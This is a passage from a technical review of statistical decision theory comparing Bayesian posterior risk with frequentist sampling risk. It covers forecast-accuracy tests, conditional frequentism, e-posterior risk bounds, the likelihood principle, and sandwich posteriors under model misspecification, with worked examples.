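A researcher could instead test the weaker hypothesis that the methods are equally accurate on average. Zhu and Timmermann show that Giacomini and White's standard error can then be wrong, because overlapping windows make the loss differences correlated even for forecasts one period ahead. Their simulations compared a forecast equal to the average of the last m observations with one that was always zero. They set the true mean to 1/√m, where the two methods have the same sampling risk, so a 5% test should reject 5% of the time. The table gives the actual rejection rates when the errors were strongly skewed.

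| Window | Forecasts | Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano | Two-block test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 25.9% | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 100 | 10.3% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 24.9% | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

This Diebold–Mariano test used a standard method to allow for correlation over many periods, but it still rejected too often. The two-block test splits the record in half and checks whether the average difference is large compared with the gap between the halves. Its rejection rates are close to 5%, but it has only one degree of freedom, so its statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant, and the test would miss many real differences.

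### Recent comparisons

*Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares Bayesian and least-squares fits of the same epidemic models to two simulated epidemics and four real outbreaks, including the 1918 flu in San Francisco and COVID-19 in Switzerland. Neither approach was consistently better. In the real outbreaks, Bayesian forecasts tended to be more accurate before the peak, and least-squares forecasts after it.

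Coverage also varied. In the first simulated epidemic, just after the peak, the least-squares 95% intervals contained none of the outcomes at one forecast horizon and 30% at the other, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them at both. In the second, for forecasts ten days ahead, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell to 40% at the peak, while the least-squares intervals' coverage never fell below 80%.

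These percentages are weak evidence about the methods' sampling risk. Karami and colleagues simulated each epidemic only once, and errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so ten daily forecasts provide much less information than ten separate epidemics would. As they describe them, their least-squares intervals account for uncertainty about the fitted curve but not for daily noise around it. Such intervals will usually be too narrow, and a non-Bayesian could easily widen them.

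*Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (2025) reports ranks instead of average losses. Across seven countries, five economic variables and two horizons, a Bayesian vector autoregression had a mean rank of 2.71, where 1 is best. Ranks prevent one volatile series from dominating the comparison, but they give small and large differences in accuracy the same weight. The 70 rankings are also not independent, since the G7 economies often rise and fall together.

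*Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) compares a new Bayesian method, VAPOR, with several alternatives on 29 economic series over 20 quarters, in enough detail to judge the size of the differences. One alternative combines a vector autoregression with the graphical lasso, a non-Bayesian method that simplifies the estimated relationships between the series' errors. Another uses the ordinary sample covariance. In the table, a positive difference favours VAPOR.

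| Method | Mean squared error | Difference from VAPOR | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPOR | 0.573 | – | – | – |
| Graphical lasso | 0.560 | −0.013 | 0.024 | 0.615 |
| Sample covariance | 0.611 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.377 |

VAPOR did significantly better than some other methods, but the record does not show whether it is more accurate than either of these. A 95% interval for the graphical lasso's error runs from about 11% below VAPOR's to about 6% above it. If the observed difference were the true one and the quarters stayed equally variable, the difference would take about 270 quarters, or nearly 70 years, to reach twice its standard error. Few economic relationships are likely to stay stable that long.

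## What does averaging over unobserved data hide?

Sampling risk averages over easy and hard data sets, so it can misstate how accurate a procedure is on the observed data. Bayesians take this as a reason to prefer posterior risk. Some frequentists respond by averaging only over samples that resemble the observed one, and others give each data set a risk bound that holds even if the prior is bad. Many Bayesians still check how their methods perform over many samples, because their priors and models may be wrong.

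### Two readings from a crude balance

*Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (Berger, 2023) gives an example with two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. In the workshop, this would be a balance where each reading is exactly 1 milligram too high or too low. We weigh a piece twice. If the readings differ, we report their average, and if they match, we subtract 1 milligram from the common reading.

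The readings differ half the time. One is then 1 too high and the other 1 too low, so their average is θ. When they match, both are too high or both too low, so subtracting 1 gives θ in half of those cases. The estimate is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, whatever θ is. A confidence set containing only this estimate has 75% coverage, and the sampling risk is 1/4 if the loss is 1 for a wrong estimate and 0 for a right one.

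Someone who has seen the readings should not report the average coverage of 75%. If the readings are 2 and 4, θ must be 3, but if both are 4, θ could be 3 or 5. Coverage is therefore 100% among samples whose readings differ and 50% among samples whose readings match. A flat prior leads to the same conclusion, with a posterior risk of 0 when the readings differ and 1/2 when they match.

Using the average to choose a whole procedure in advance does no harm. Suppose a laboratory can determine θ exactly for a fee of 0.3. Never using the laboratory has a sampling risk of 0.25, always using it costs 0.3, and using it only when the readings match costs 0.15 on average. The last plan is best under both sampling risk and posterior risk. But someone who already has two matching readings would be mistaken to decline the test because the fee exceeds the average risk of 0.25, since their risk given those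 readings is 0.5.

The same thing happens with ordinary intervals. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, considers seven normal readings with an average of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the mean is 1 ± 0.92. The experimenter then remembers more sources of error and says that the true standard deviation, σ, is above 1.5. Even if σ were exactly 1.5, the 95% interval would be 1 ± 1.11, so 1 ± 0.92 is too narrow.

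Yet the narrow interval still has exactly 95% coverage over all samples, because samples that overestimate σ make up for those that underestimate it. This sample's standard deviation of 1 is an underestimate, and among samples with that standard deviation, the interval contains the true mean about 90% of the time if σ is 1.5 and 78% if σ is 2. Little's Bayesian interval, which uses a default prior that excludes values of σ below 1.5, is 1 ± 1.45.

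### The likelihood principle

The likelihood function is f(x | θ) with the observed data x fixed and θ varying. According to the likelihood principle, two data sets with proportional likelihood functions should lead to the same conclusions about θ. Data that might have occurred but did not are then irrelevant. Posterior risk satisfies the principle if the prior and the loss stay the same, because Bayes' theorem uses the data only through the likelihood and any constant factor cancels.

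Sampling risk does not obey the likelihood principle. In a standard example that Little repeats, one person tosses a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads. Another tosses until the third head appears, which takes 12 tosses. If θ is the probability of heads, both likelihoods are proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹. But the usual tests of a fair coin against one that favours tails give different p-values. The first person's is 0.073, the probability of three or fewer heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin. The second person's is 0.033, the probability that a fair coin takes 12 or more tosses to give three heads. Only the second person rejects fairness at the 5% level. Under a uniform prior, both people have a posterior probability of 0.046 that θ is at least 1/2.

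In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many frequentists accept. The first allows statisticians to reduce the data to a summary that keeps all the information about θ. The second requires them to condition on any feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. Little puts "prove" in quotation marks when he describes this result and notes that later authors have called for a re-examination of the principle.

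Bayesians who use default priors can also violate the principle. Jeffreys' prior depends on the sampling model, so it differs between the two coin experiments. The posterior mean of θ is 0.269 for the first person and 0.240 for the second. The principle therefore supports posterior risk only when the prior does not depend on the design.

The dispute matters in clinical trials, where researchers often look at early results to decide whether to stop. A frequentist adjusts the final test for these looks, and a Bayesian does not. Little observes that each side cites this as a counterexample to the other's theory. He sides with the Bayesians on inference, but adds that early looks make the conclusion more sensitive to the prior.

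### Averaging over similar samples

Conditional frequentists accept the objection but still hold θ fixed. They choose a statistic that measures how informative a sample is, then average only over samples with the same value of that statistic. For the crude balance, Berger uses the distance between the two readings. Coverage is 100% when the distance is 2 and 50% when it is 0. Each distance occurs half the time, so the reported coverage still averages 75%.

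Sampling risk itself favours the conditional reports. Berger treats the reported confidence as an estimate of whether the set contains θ, which counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and scores it by squared error. Always reporting 0.75 has a risk of

(3/4)(0.25)² + (1/4)(0.75)² = 3/16.

Reporting 1 or 0.5, depending on the readings, has a risk of (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(0.5)² = 2/16 at every θ, so the conditional report dominates the constant one. Some of the fault therefore lies in reporting one number for all samples.

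It is hard to choose which statistic to condition on. Ideally it is ancillary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on θ, as with the distance between the readings. Conditioning on too much is useless. If we condition on both readings and hold θ fixed, only one sample is left, so the coverage is 1 if the estimate is right and 0 if it is wrong, and we do not know which.

There may also be several ancillary statistics, and conditioning on different ones can give different risks. Suppose two balances have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1, and we estimate the correlation between their errors by averaging the product of the errors over ten pairs. Each balance's errors, taken alone, have a distribution that does not depend on the correlation, so each set is ancillary. If the correlation is zero, the estimate has a sampling risk of 0.1. If the squared errors sum to 5 for the first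 balance and 20 for the second, averaging only over samples with the same errors on the first balance gives a risk of 0.05, while holding the second balance's errors fixed instead gives 0.2. Conditioning on both would again leave a single sample.

Similar disagreements affect common methods. Little compares two treatments that succeeded for 170 of 172 patients and 162 of 171 patients. Pearson's chi-squared test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.016. Fisher's exact test, which considers only tables with the same total number of successes, gives 0.030. That total is not quite ancillary, and Little finds hardly any agreement on whether to condition on it.

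Rubin (2019), who discussed such conditioning with Jerzy Neyman in the 1970s, reports in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* that Neyman thought nobody could define it correctly. Berger is less pessimistic, but says good conditioning statistics are very difficult to find in general. Statisticians who want conditional guarantees now usually start from a default prior, which makes the conditioning automatic, and then show that the resulting procedure performs well over repeated samples.

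### Risk bounds that survive a bad prior

In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) offers a different reply, a risk bound that depends on the data, like posterior risk, but has a guarantee that holds at every θ. He builds the bound from e-variables. An e-variable for θ is a nonnegative function of the data, S_θ(x), whose average over samples is at most 1 when θ is the true value, so a large S_θ(x) is evidence against θ.

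The e-posterior is the reciprocal, 1/S_θ(x). It is high for values of θ that fit the data well, but it is not a probability distribution and can exceed 1. For a nonnegative loss, the risk bound for an estimate a is

R̄(x, a) = max over θ of L(θ, a)/S_θ(x).

For every procedure δ and every θ, the ratio L(θ, δ(X))/R̄(X, δ(X)) is guaranteed to average at most 1 over samples. The bound R̄(x, δ(x)) is a maximum over all θ, so it is at least L(θ, δ(x))/S_θ(x) for the true θ. The ratio is therefore at most S_θ(x), which averages at most 1.

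Dividing the marginal density m(x) under any proper prior by f(x | θ) gives an e-variable. Its average under θ is ∫ m(x) dx = 1, whether or not the prior is well chosen. The e-posterior is then the posterior density divided by the prior density. For a single reading with variance 1, another e-variable is the average of the reading's densities under θ − √2 and θ + √2, divided by its density under θ. Grünwald chose this spacing to suit squared error.

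The table applies both constructions to the original workshop problem, with a standard normal prior.

| Estimate and measure | Reading 0 | Reading 2 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the reading: posterior risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halve the reading: bound from the same prior | 1.04 | 9.3 | 441 |
| Report the reading: posterior risk | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Report the reading: bound from the same prior | 1.04 | 2.8 | 57 |
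| Report the reading: two-point bound | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The posterior risk of halving the reading stays at 0.5 even when the reading is 4, which is unusual under the prior. If θ is actually 4, halving has a sampling risk of 4.25. The e-posterior bound from the same prior rises to 441, which is too large to be useful but would not make anyone overconfident. Grünwald describes such bounds as "loose rather than wrong". The two-point bound is much tighter here, at 45% above the sampling risk of reporting the reading itself. With n readings, it is 1.45/n if the statistician knows n in advance.

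Under either construction, the reading itself is the estimate with the smallest bound. The prior affects the size of the bound but does not pull the estimate toward zero, so a workshop that trusts its prior loses the benefit of halving the reading.

The bounds are most useful when the stakes depend on the data. Grünwald imagines a vaccine trial whose planners intended to vaccinate people over 60 if the vaccine worked. The results are unexpectedly strong, so policy makers consider vaccinating every adult, which multiplies the loss from a mistake. If they promise in advance to keep the stakes times the bound below some limit, the expected loss stays below that limit at every θ, even if they don't say how they will set the stakes.

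Posterior risk gives no such protection at a fixed θ. Suppose the workshop reports the reading, and the stakes, which multiply the loss, rise from 1 to 10 when the reading is more than 2 milligrams from zero. Under a flat prior, the posterior risk is 1 times the stakes, so it averages 1.41 over readings if θ is 0. The actual loss averages 3.35, because the stakes are high when the error is large. The two-point bound holds but is loose, since it guarantees only that the average loss is at most 14.5.

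In Grünwald's more extreme example, the number of readings also depends on the data. Someone keeps weighing until the average is at least k standard errors from the true value θ, which always happens eventually. If the stakes equal the number of readings, the flat-prior posterior risk is 1, but the actual loss is at least k². Following this rule on purpose requires knowing θ, but a researcher who keeps collecting data until a test rejects a true hypothesis follows it unknowingly.

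The stakes are known once the data are known, so a Bayesian can correctly reply that posterior risk would be right on average if θ came from a proper prior and the statistician used that prior. The e-posterior is for people who cannot rely on that condition.

Its guarantee also averages over data that did not occur. For the crude balance, let S_θ be 2 when the readings match and 0 when they differ. The risk bounds are then 1/2 and 0, the same as the posterior risks (Grünwald counts infinity times zero as zero). But S_θ could instead be 4 when both readings equal θ − 1 and 0 otherwise. The bound for matching readings is then only 1/4, although the estimate is wrong in half of those samples. The guarantee still holds because the ratio of loss to bound averages 2 when the readings match and counts as 0 when they differ. Grünwald calls his approach "quasi-conditional" for reasons like this, and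 considers the meaning of the guarantee the approach's main open problem.

The use of a ratio may seem arbitrary, but there is an argument for it in hypothesis testing, where the same ratio appears when researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, proves that bounding the average ratio of actual to reported error is the only criterion that satisfies three axioms:

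1. Validity depends only on how often the test reaches each decision.
2. At a fixed level, the criterion agrees with ordinary testing.
3. Choosing at random between valid tests gives a valid test, and choosing at random between invalid tests gives an invalid one.

Someone who rejects the second half of the third axiom can still defend p-values. Koning shows that choosing between two invalid p-values by coin toss can produce a valid one.

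### Real problems and imagined repetitions

Berger thinks Bayesians should care about averages over samples, provided they are averages over real uses of a method on different problems. His empirical frequentist principle requires that, in repeated practical use, a method's average actual accuracy be at least as high as its average reported accuracy.

Berger contrasts this with procedural frequentism, the textbook practice of imagining repeated samples from one problem with θ fixed. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) rejected the idea that error rates have meaning only in such repetitions. He described a long sequence of tests in astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and other fields, each with its own hypothesis and significance level. He said the frequency of false rejections across these tests will be close to the average of the chosen levels.

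The two versions agree for intervals with the same coverage at every θ, but they can differ in hypothesis testing. Suppose half of all tested hypotheses are true and every test has a 5% significance level. If the tests detect a false hypothesis half the time, then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9.1%, of the rejected hypotheses are true. If they detect a false hypothesis only 5% of the time, half of the rejected hypotheses are true. The 5% error rate is correct for imagined samples from a true hypothesis, but a scientist who has just rejected a hypothesis usually wants to know how often such rejections are wrong.

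That calculation needs the share of true hypotheses, which is a prior. Rousseau (2023), in *Discussion of Four Types of Frequentism*, objects that the empirical principle is too vague because it does not specify how closely related the problems must be or whether their parameters are random. She notes that the principle supports reporting posterior risk if the parameters do come from the statistician's prior. Berger replies in his *Rejoinder* (2023) that he left the principle imprecise to keep it flexible, but he agrees that it should concern observable events, which include rejections but not the set of all true hypotheses.

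The principle alone does not answer the conditioning objection. Always reporting 75% for the crude balance satisfies the principle, since the set contains θ 75% of the time. But the principle does rule out reporting the misleading risk bounds of 1/4 and 0 as error rates, because they average 1/8 while the actual error rate is 1/4.

It also changes how we judge the earlier binomial interval for 50 trials, whose worst-case coverage is 88.4%. Coverage drops that low because the number of successes must be a whole number. If there are no successes, the interval for the success probability θ runs from 0 to about 0.049. Coverage is about 96.5% when θ is just below that endpoint. Once θ is just above it, the interval misses θ whenever there are no successes, which happens 8% of the time, so coverage falls to 88.4%.

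A procedural frequentist would call this an 88.4% interval. Bayarri and Berger call it a 95% interval, because θ would vary across a series of real problems and average coverage over nearby values stays close to 95%. If a scientific theory made the value 0.049 especially important, they argue, researchers should test that value instead of computing an interval, and their sample sizes would vary anyway. Averaging over samples of 40 to 60 trials also removes much of the drop in coverage.

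Averaging over θ can hide failures too. The original version of this interval runs between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior under Jeffreys' prior, so it never includes 0 or 1. Its coverage is therefore zero when θ is 0 or 1, yet its local average coverage is virtually the same as that of the modified version. If a workshop had many batches with no scratched pieces, the interval would be wrong for every one of them. The local average is a good guide only if the actual values of θ are distributed roughly as it assumes.

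### Should a Bayesian check a posterior?

A Bayesian with the right prior does not need such checks. If the workshop's deviations have mean 0 and variance 1, the 90% posterior interval from one reading is x/2 ± 1.16, and it contains the true deviation for exactly 90% of pieces. Coverage is about 98% for pieces with θ = 0 and only 25% for pieces with θ = 3, but deviations as large as 3 are rare. Bayarri and Berger accept that, in principle, someone whose prior accurately reflects their beliefs can rely on Bayes' theorem for the rest. Cyan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, goes further and regards the posterior as the answer people want, with exact frequentist validity a secondary concern.

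In practice, however, people think through only part of a prior. Bayarri and Berger point out that a complete prior for even one normal mean involves infinitely many judgements. People might specify a median and a quartile, then pick a convenient curve that fits them. Berger adds that priors based on personal judgement are often too narrow. If the deviations actually have a variance of 4, the workshop's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time. The workshop couldn't detect this from the posterior for a single piece, but it could from a record of pieces whose true masses later became known.

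Calibrated Bayes turns this into a working method. Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) argues that an applied Bayesian's tools should include frequency calculations. Little quotes Rubin's advice to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". In Little's version, statisticians use Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions under a model and frequentist methods to develop and criticise the model. He considers Bayesian methods strong at the first task and weak at the second, and frequentist methods the reverse.

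One of the two main ways to check a model against the data, used by the statistician George Box, is to compare the observed data with their marginal distribution, m(x). Under the workshop's prior, readings should have a variance of 2, but if the deviations have a variance of 4, the readings have a variance of 5. A 5% test of the readings' variance would detect this difference about 22% of the time with one piece and about 90% with 20. Box's check depends heavily on the prior, even when the prior hardly affects the posterior, and is hard to use with improper priors.

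Rubin instead draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new data from them and checks whether the observed data look typical. Little applies this to the seven readings with a standard deviation of 1. If σ is above 1.5, a new sample would have a variance that low about 6.5% of the time, a probability he calls low but not exceptional. Critics object that this check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, so its p-values do not behave like ordinary ones.

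A statistician can also test the procedure by simulation. Bayarri and Berger describe 95% intervals for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease, based on three samples of 20 people. At three settings of the true rates, intervals from Jeffreys' prior missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. A standard method based on log odds missed between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time, and the best non-Bayesian method missed between 3.7% and 5.3%. The Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average. The test is small, with only three settings, but fair, because the simulations fixed the true rates instead of drawing them from the Bayesian's prior.

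A coherent Bayesian may still ask why coverage at implausible values of θ should matter after the data are observed. Rubin (2019) proposes a compromise called conditional calibration. For each possible θ, the statistician simulates data and records the procedure's coverage and how often the simulated data resemble the observed data. Good coverage matters most at the values of θ where that resemblance is most frequent.

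The workshop's 90% interval has 25% coverage at θ = 3, which is worrying after some readings but not others. At a reading of 0, the likelihood of θ = 3 is about 1% of the maximum, so the poor coverage hardly matters. At a reading of 2, the likelihood is about 61% of the maximum, and someone who doubts the prior should not rely on the interval. Rubin asks the statistician to decide before seeing the data what counts as a resemblance and how to compare procedures. The method does not combine coverage and relative likelihood into a single score, so the statistician must still judge how much poor coverage to accept at a plausible θ.

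## Do the criteria converge with more data, and what if the model is wrong?

With enough data, posterior risk and sampling risk usually agree closely if the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters. If the model is wrong, one risk can remain several times the other no matter how many observations the statistician collects.

### Large samples from a correct model

Suppose the workshop weighs one piece n times, with an error variance of 1 and a standard normal prior for the deviation θ. The Bayes rule under squared error has posterior risk 1/(n + 1) for every data set. Its variance is n/(n + 1)² and its bias is −θ/(n + 1), so its sampling risk is (n + θ²)/(n + 1)². Dividing sampling risk by posterior risk gives

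(n + θ²)/(n + 1).

For a piece with θ = 3, this ratio is 5 with one reading, 1.7 with ten and 1.08 with a hundred. Both risks fall toward zero and their ratio approaches 1, because the readings eventually outweigh the prior.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this agreement to many other models. Requadt, Li and Munk (2025), in *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions*, give a standard version with these conditions:

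1. The observations are independent draws from the model at a true value θ₀, which is not on the edge of the parameter space.
2. The density changes smoothly with θ near θ₀, and the Fisher information I is positive. This is the variance of the derivative of the log density, and it measures how much one observation reveals about θ.
3. As n grows, some test can distinguish θ₀ from all values more than a given distance away, with error probabilities that approach zero.
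4. The prior density is continuous and positive near θ₀.

The posterior then approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(nI), centred at an efficient estimate such as the maximum likelihood estimate. An efficient estimate has the smallest possible variance in large samples, which is also 1/(nI). The posterior therefore spreads around the estimate about as widely as the estimate spreads around the truth, and averaging a loss over either distribution gives nearly the same answer. For squared error, the argument also requires limits on the tails, because a tiny probability of an enormous error can dominate the average.

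The two criteria can disagree even with unlimited data if the prior excludes the true value. Suppose the prior is uniform between −2 and 2 but the true deviation is 3. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates just below 2, so posterior risk falls to zero while sampling risk approaches 1.

The theorem also fails if the errors are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, because the density has jumps that move with θ. Under a flat prior, the posterior is uniform over an interval for every n, so it never becomes normal. In large samples, the posterior risk of the interval's midpoint is less than half its sampling risk about 52% of the time and more than double it about 14% of the time. The two risks agree on average because of the shift symmetry, but for individual data sets their ratio does not converge to 1.

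Weighing more pieces once each does not resolve the conflict over the James–Stein estimator either, because each new piece adds a parameter.

### Does the choice of loss still matter?

In large samples, many losses give almost the same estimate. For n exponential lifetimes with average Y, the Bayes rule under the right-Haar prior is nY/(n − 1) for squared error and nY/(n + 1) for relative squared error. With five lifetimes, the first estimate is 50% larger than the second. With 500, it is 0.4% larger, a small difference compared with the standard error of Y, which is about 4.5% of the true mean.

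Most earlier theory covered losses that depend only on the difference between the estimate and θ. Requadt and colleagues extend it to losses that are approximately quadratic near the truth:

L(θ, a) = A(θ)(a − θ)² + a smaller remainder.

The Bayes estimator is approximately normal in large samples, with variance 1/(nI), if A is continuous and positive at the true value, the loss does not grow too fast, the prior has a finite variance, and the estimator converges to the true value. The result covers KL loss and squared Wasserstein distance in suitable models, as well as several losses from machine learning.

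One of their examples is the Pareto distribution, a model for quantities with a long upper tail. Its shape parameter controls how quickly the tail falls. If the true shape is 3, squared Wasserstein loss is six times as high for an estimate of 2.5 as for an estimate of 3.5, but only 18% higher for 2.95 than for 3.05. As the estimates get closer to the truth, the asymmetry fades, and the estimator behaves as it would under squared error.

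Some asymmetries in the loss still matter in large samples. Suppose the loss is 9 for each milligram by which we underestimate θ and 1 for each milligram by which we overestimate it, so the loss has a corner at zero error instead of a smooth curve. The best estimate is then the 90th percentile of the posterior, which stays about 1.28 posterior standard deviations above the mean for every n. An error in the posterior's width therefore affects the estimate even when n is large.

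### A balance noisier than the model assumes

Suppose the statistician assumes an error variance of 1, but the balance has an error variance of 4. With 25 readings and a flat prior, the statistician's posterior for θ is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1/25, so the reported posterior risk of x̄ under squared error is 0.04. The sampling risk is 4/25, or 0.16. With 2,500 readings, the posterior risk is 0.0004 and the sampling risk is 0.0016, which is still four times as large.

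Assuming the wrong variance does not change the estimate under squared error, because the posterior mean is x̄ whatever variance the model assumes. It does change the estimate under the asymmetric loss, which is the 90th percentile of the posterior. The assumed posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the estimate is x̄ + 0.26. With the correct standard deviation of 0.4, it would be x̄ + 0.51.

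| Loss and estimate | Posterior risk under the assumed model | Sampling risk under the true process |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, x̄ | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Asymmetric loss, x̄ + 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Asymmetric loss, x̄ + 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Under the asymmetric loss, the estimate with the lower posterior risk has the higher sampling risk. The 95% posterior interval, x̄ ± 0.39, contains the true deviation only 67% of the time.

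This mistake is easy to find and fix. A 5% test of the kind calibrated Bayesians recommend would detect the excess variance in more than 99% of samples of 25, and the statistician could then estimate the variance instead of assuming it. Other errors are harder to fix, such as noise whose variance changes from one observation to the next in an unknown way.

### The sandwich posterior

If the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate usually approaches the pseudo-true value, the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence. Here that value is the true deviation because the assumed model has the correct mean. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (Hoff and Wakefield, 2018) shows how to find the estimate's variance without assuming the model is correct.

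The score of an observation is the derivative of its log density with respect to θ. Let J be the variance of the score at the pseudo-true value, and let H be the average of minus the second derivative of the log density, both under the true process. The scores sum to zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, so a linear approximation gives

estimate − pseudo-true value ≈ (sum of the scores at the pseudo-true value)/(nH).

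The sum of n independent scores has variance nJ, so the estimate has variance approximately

H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

With several parameters, J and H are matrices and this formula gives the sandwich covariance matrix, so called because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n, the usual posterior variance. In the example, the score is x − θ, so J = 4, H = 1 and the sandwich variance is 4/25, the correct value.

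In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Müller (2013) proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution with this covariance, centred at the maximum likelihood estimate. He shows that decisions based on this artificial posterior generally have lower sampling risk in large samples. For the asymmetric loss above, it reduces the risk from 0.89 to 0.70. There is no improvement under squared error, because the two posteriors have the same mean.

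The earlier result on shifts helps explain why this works. In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal around the pseudo-true value with the sandwich covariance, so the two risks agree if the posterior has that covariance too. The sandwich posterior replaces the ordinary posterior's incorrect spread with this covariance.

The correction applies only to the spread. If the balance also reads 0.5 milligrams too high on average, the pseudo-true value is 0.5 above the true deviation. The sandwich variance is still 0.16, but the mean squared error for the true deviation is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. More readings would reduce only the 0.16, because the 0.25 comes from the bias.

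The sandwich variance must also be estimated from data, which can be a problem in small samples. Hoff and Wakefield simulated a regression in which the noise grew with the predictor, although the model assumed constant noise. With 500 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the uncorrected posterior contained the true slope only 68% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% for sandwich intervals. With ten observations, intervals that treated the estimated J as exact had coverage of only 65% under a flat prior. Treating J as unknown, with its own prior, raised this to 87%. Coverage reached 95% with an added prior centred at the true coefficients, but an analyst could not count on having such a prior in practice.

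Software can estimate the correction from an ordinary MCMC run. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) measures each observation's influence on a posterior mean as n times the posterior covariance between that observation's log density and the quantity of interest. For the workshop's flat-prior posterior, the influence of reading xᵢ is exactly xᵢ − x̄. The method gives a variance of s²/n, where s² is the sample variance, so it recovers about 0.16 even though the model assumes unit noise.

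In their four simulation studies, posterior standard deviations were much too small when the model was wrong. The new standard errors closely matched those from the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled data sets. With 200 shortened refits, the bootstrap takes about 60 times as much computation.

Another approach is to change the likelihood before computing the posterior. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reviews several such methods, including tempered posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power. In the workshop, a power of 1/4 increases the posterior variance from 0.04 to 0.16. With several parameters, a single power usually cannot correct the spread in every direction.

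### Predictive distributions from a wrong model

Averaging the model's densities over the sandwich posterior also gives a forecast. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues) compares this forecast with the standard Bayesian predictive distribution and with a plug-in forecast at the posterior mean. The comparison uses twice the KL loss, and the forecasts are for an independent data set of the same size as the original.

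For one parameter, let r = J/H, which is 1 for a correct model and 4 for the workshop's balance. After subtracting a term that all three forecasts share, their large-sample risks are:

| Forecast | Risk | With r = 1 | With r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2r | 2 | 8 |
| Standard Bayesian | r + log 2 | 1.69 | 4.69 |
| Sandwich Bayesian | log(1 + r) + 2r/(1 + r) | 1.69 | 3.21 |

Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the sandwich forecast never has higher risk than the standard Bayesian forecast. They assume a smooth model, a fixed number of parameters, and data whose dependence dies out over time. They also show that, with P parameters, the standard Bayesian forecast does better than the plug-in forecast under the further condition that the trace of JH⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries, is at least P.

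This condition is stronger than necessary. Under the paper's risk formulas, the standard Bayesian forecast has lower risk than the plug-in forecast whenever the trace exceeds P log 2, or about 0.69P. The plug-in forecast can have the lower risk if the model greatly overstates the noise. With a true variance of 0.5, for example, r is 0.5, and the risks are 1.00 for the plug-in forecast, 1.07 for the sandwich forecast and 1.19 for the standard Bayesian forecast.

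Li and colleagues expect their condition to hold in most applications because robust standard errors are usually larger than ordinary ones. They also analyze a regression with unequal noise variances, where the risk formulas are exact for every sample size. In this regression, the condition holds if the noise tends to be larger at extreme predictor values, but it can fail if the noise is smallest at those values.

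None of these forecasts corrects the model. The next table gives the KL risks for the workshop's balance after 25 readings, assuming the sandwich variance is known.

| Forecast | Next reading | Next 25 readings together |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, assumed variance 1 | 0.887 | 22.2 |
| Standard Bayesian, assumed variance 1 | 0.826 | 20.5 |
| Sandwich Bayesian, assumed variance 1 | 0.674 | 19.8 |
| Bayesian with the correct variance, 4 | 0.020 | 0.35 |

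The sandwich forecast for the next reading has a variance of 1.16, although the forecast error has a variance of 4.16. The forecast includes the extra uncertainty about θ but still uses the wrong noise variance for the reading itself. Correcting the noise variance improves the forecast far more than changing the posterior does.

### Good forecasts from a misplaced posterior

A Bayesian forecast can do almost as well as the best distribution in the model even when the posterior is far from the best parameter. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020) prove this in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk* for normal models with an unknown mean and a fixed variance. They measure a forecast's excess risk, its KL risk minus that of the best distribution in the model.

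For one mean and an assumed variance of 1, the flat-prior forecast is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1 + 1/n. If the true variance is σ², the squared forecast error averages σ²(1 + 1/n). Apart from a constant, the expected log score is therefore

½[log(1 + 1/n) + σ²(1 + 1/n)/(1 + 1/n)] = ½ log(1 + 1/n) + ½σ².

The best distribution in the model has an expected log score of ½σ², apart from the same constant. The excess risk is therefore ½ log(1 + 1/n) for any true distribution with a finite variance, and Mourtada and Gaïffas show that no forecast has a lower worst-case excess risk. The plug-in forecast's excess risk is σ²/(2n), which grows without limit as σ² increases.

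Suppose the true variance is 100 and n is 25. The posterior standard deviation is 0.2, but x̄ misses the true mean by more than twice that amount about 84% of the time. Even so, the Bayesian forecast has an excess risk of only 0.02, compared with 2 for the plug-in forecast. For any fixed true variance, the posterior eventually concentrates near the best parameter, but the result shows that the Bayesian forecast can be competitive long before then.

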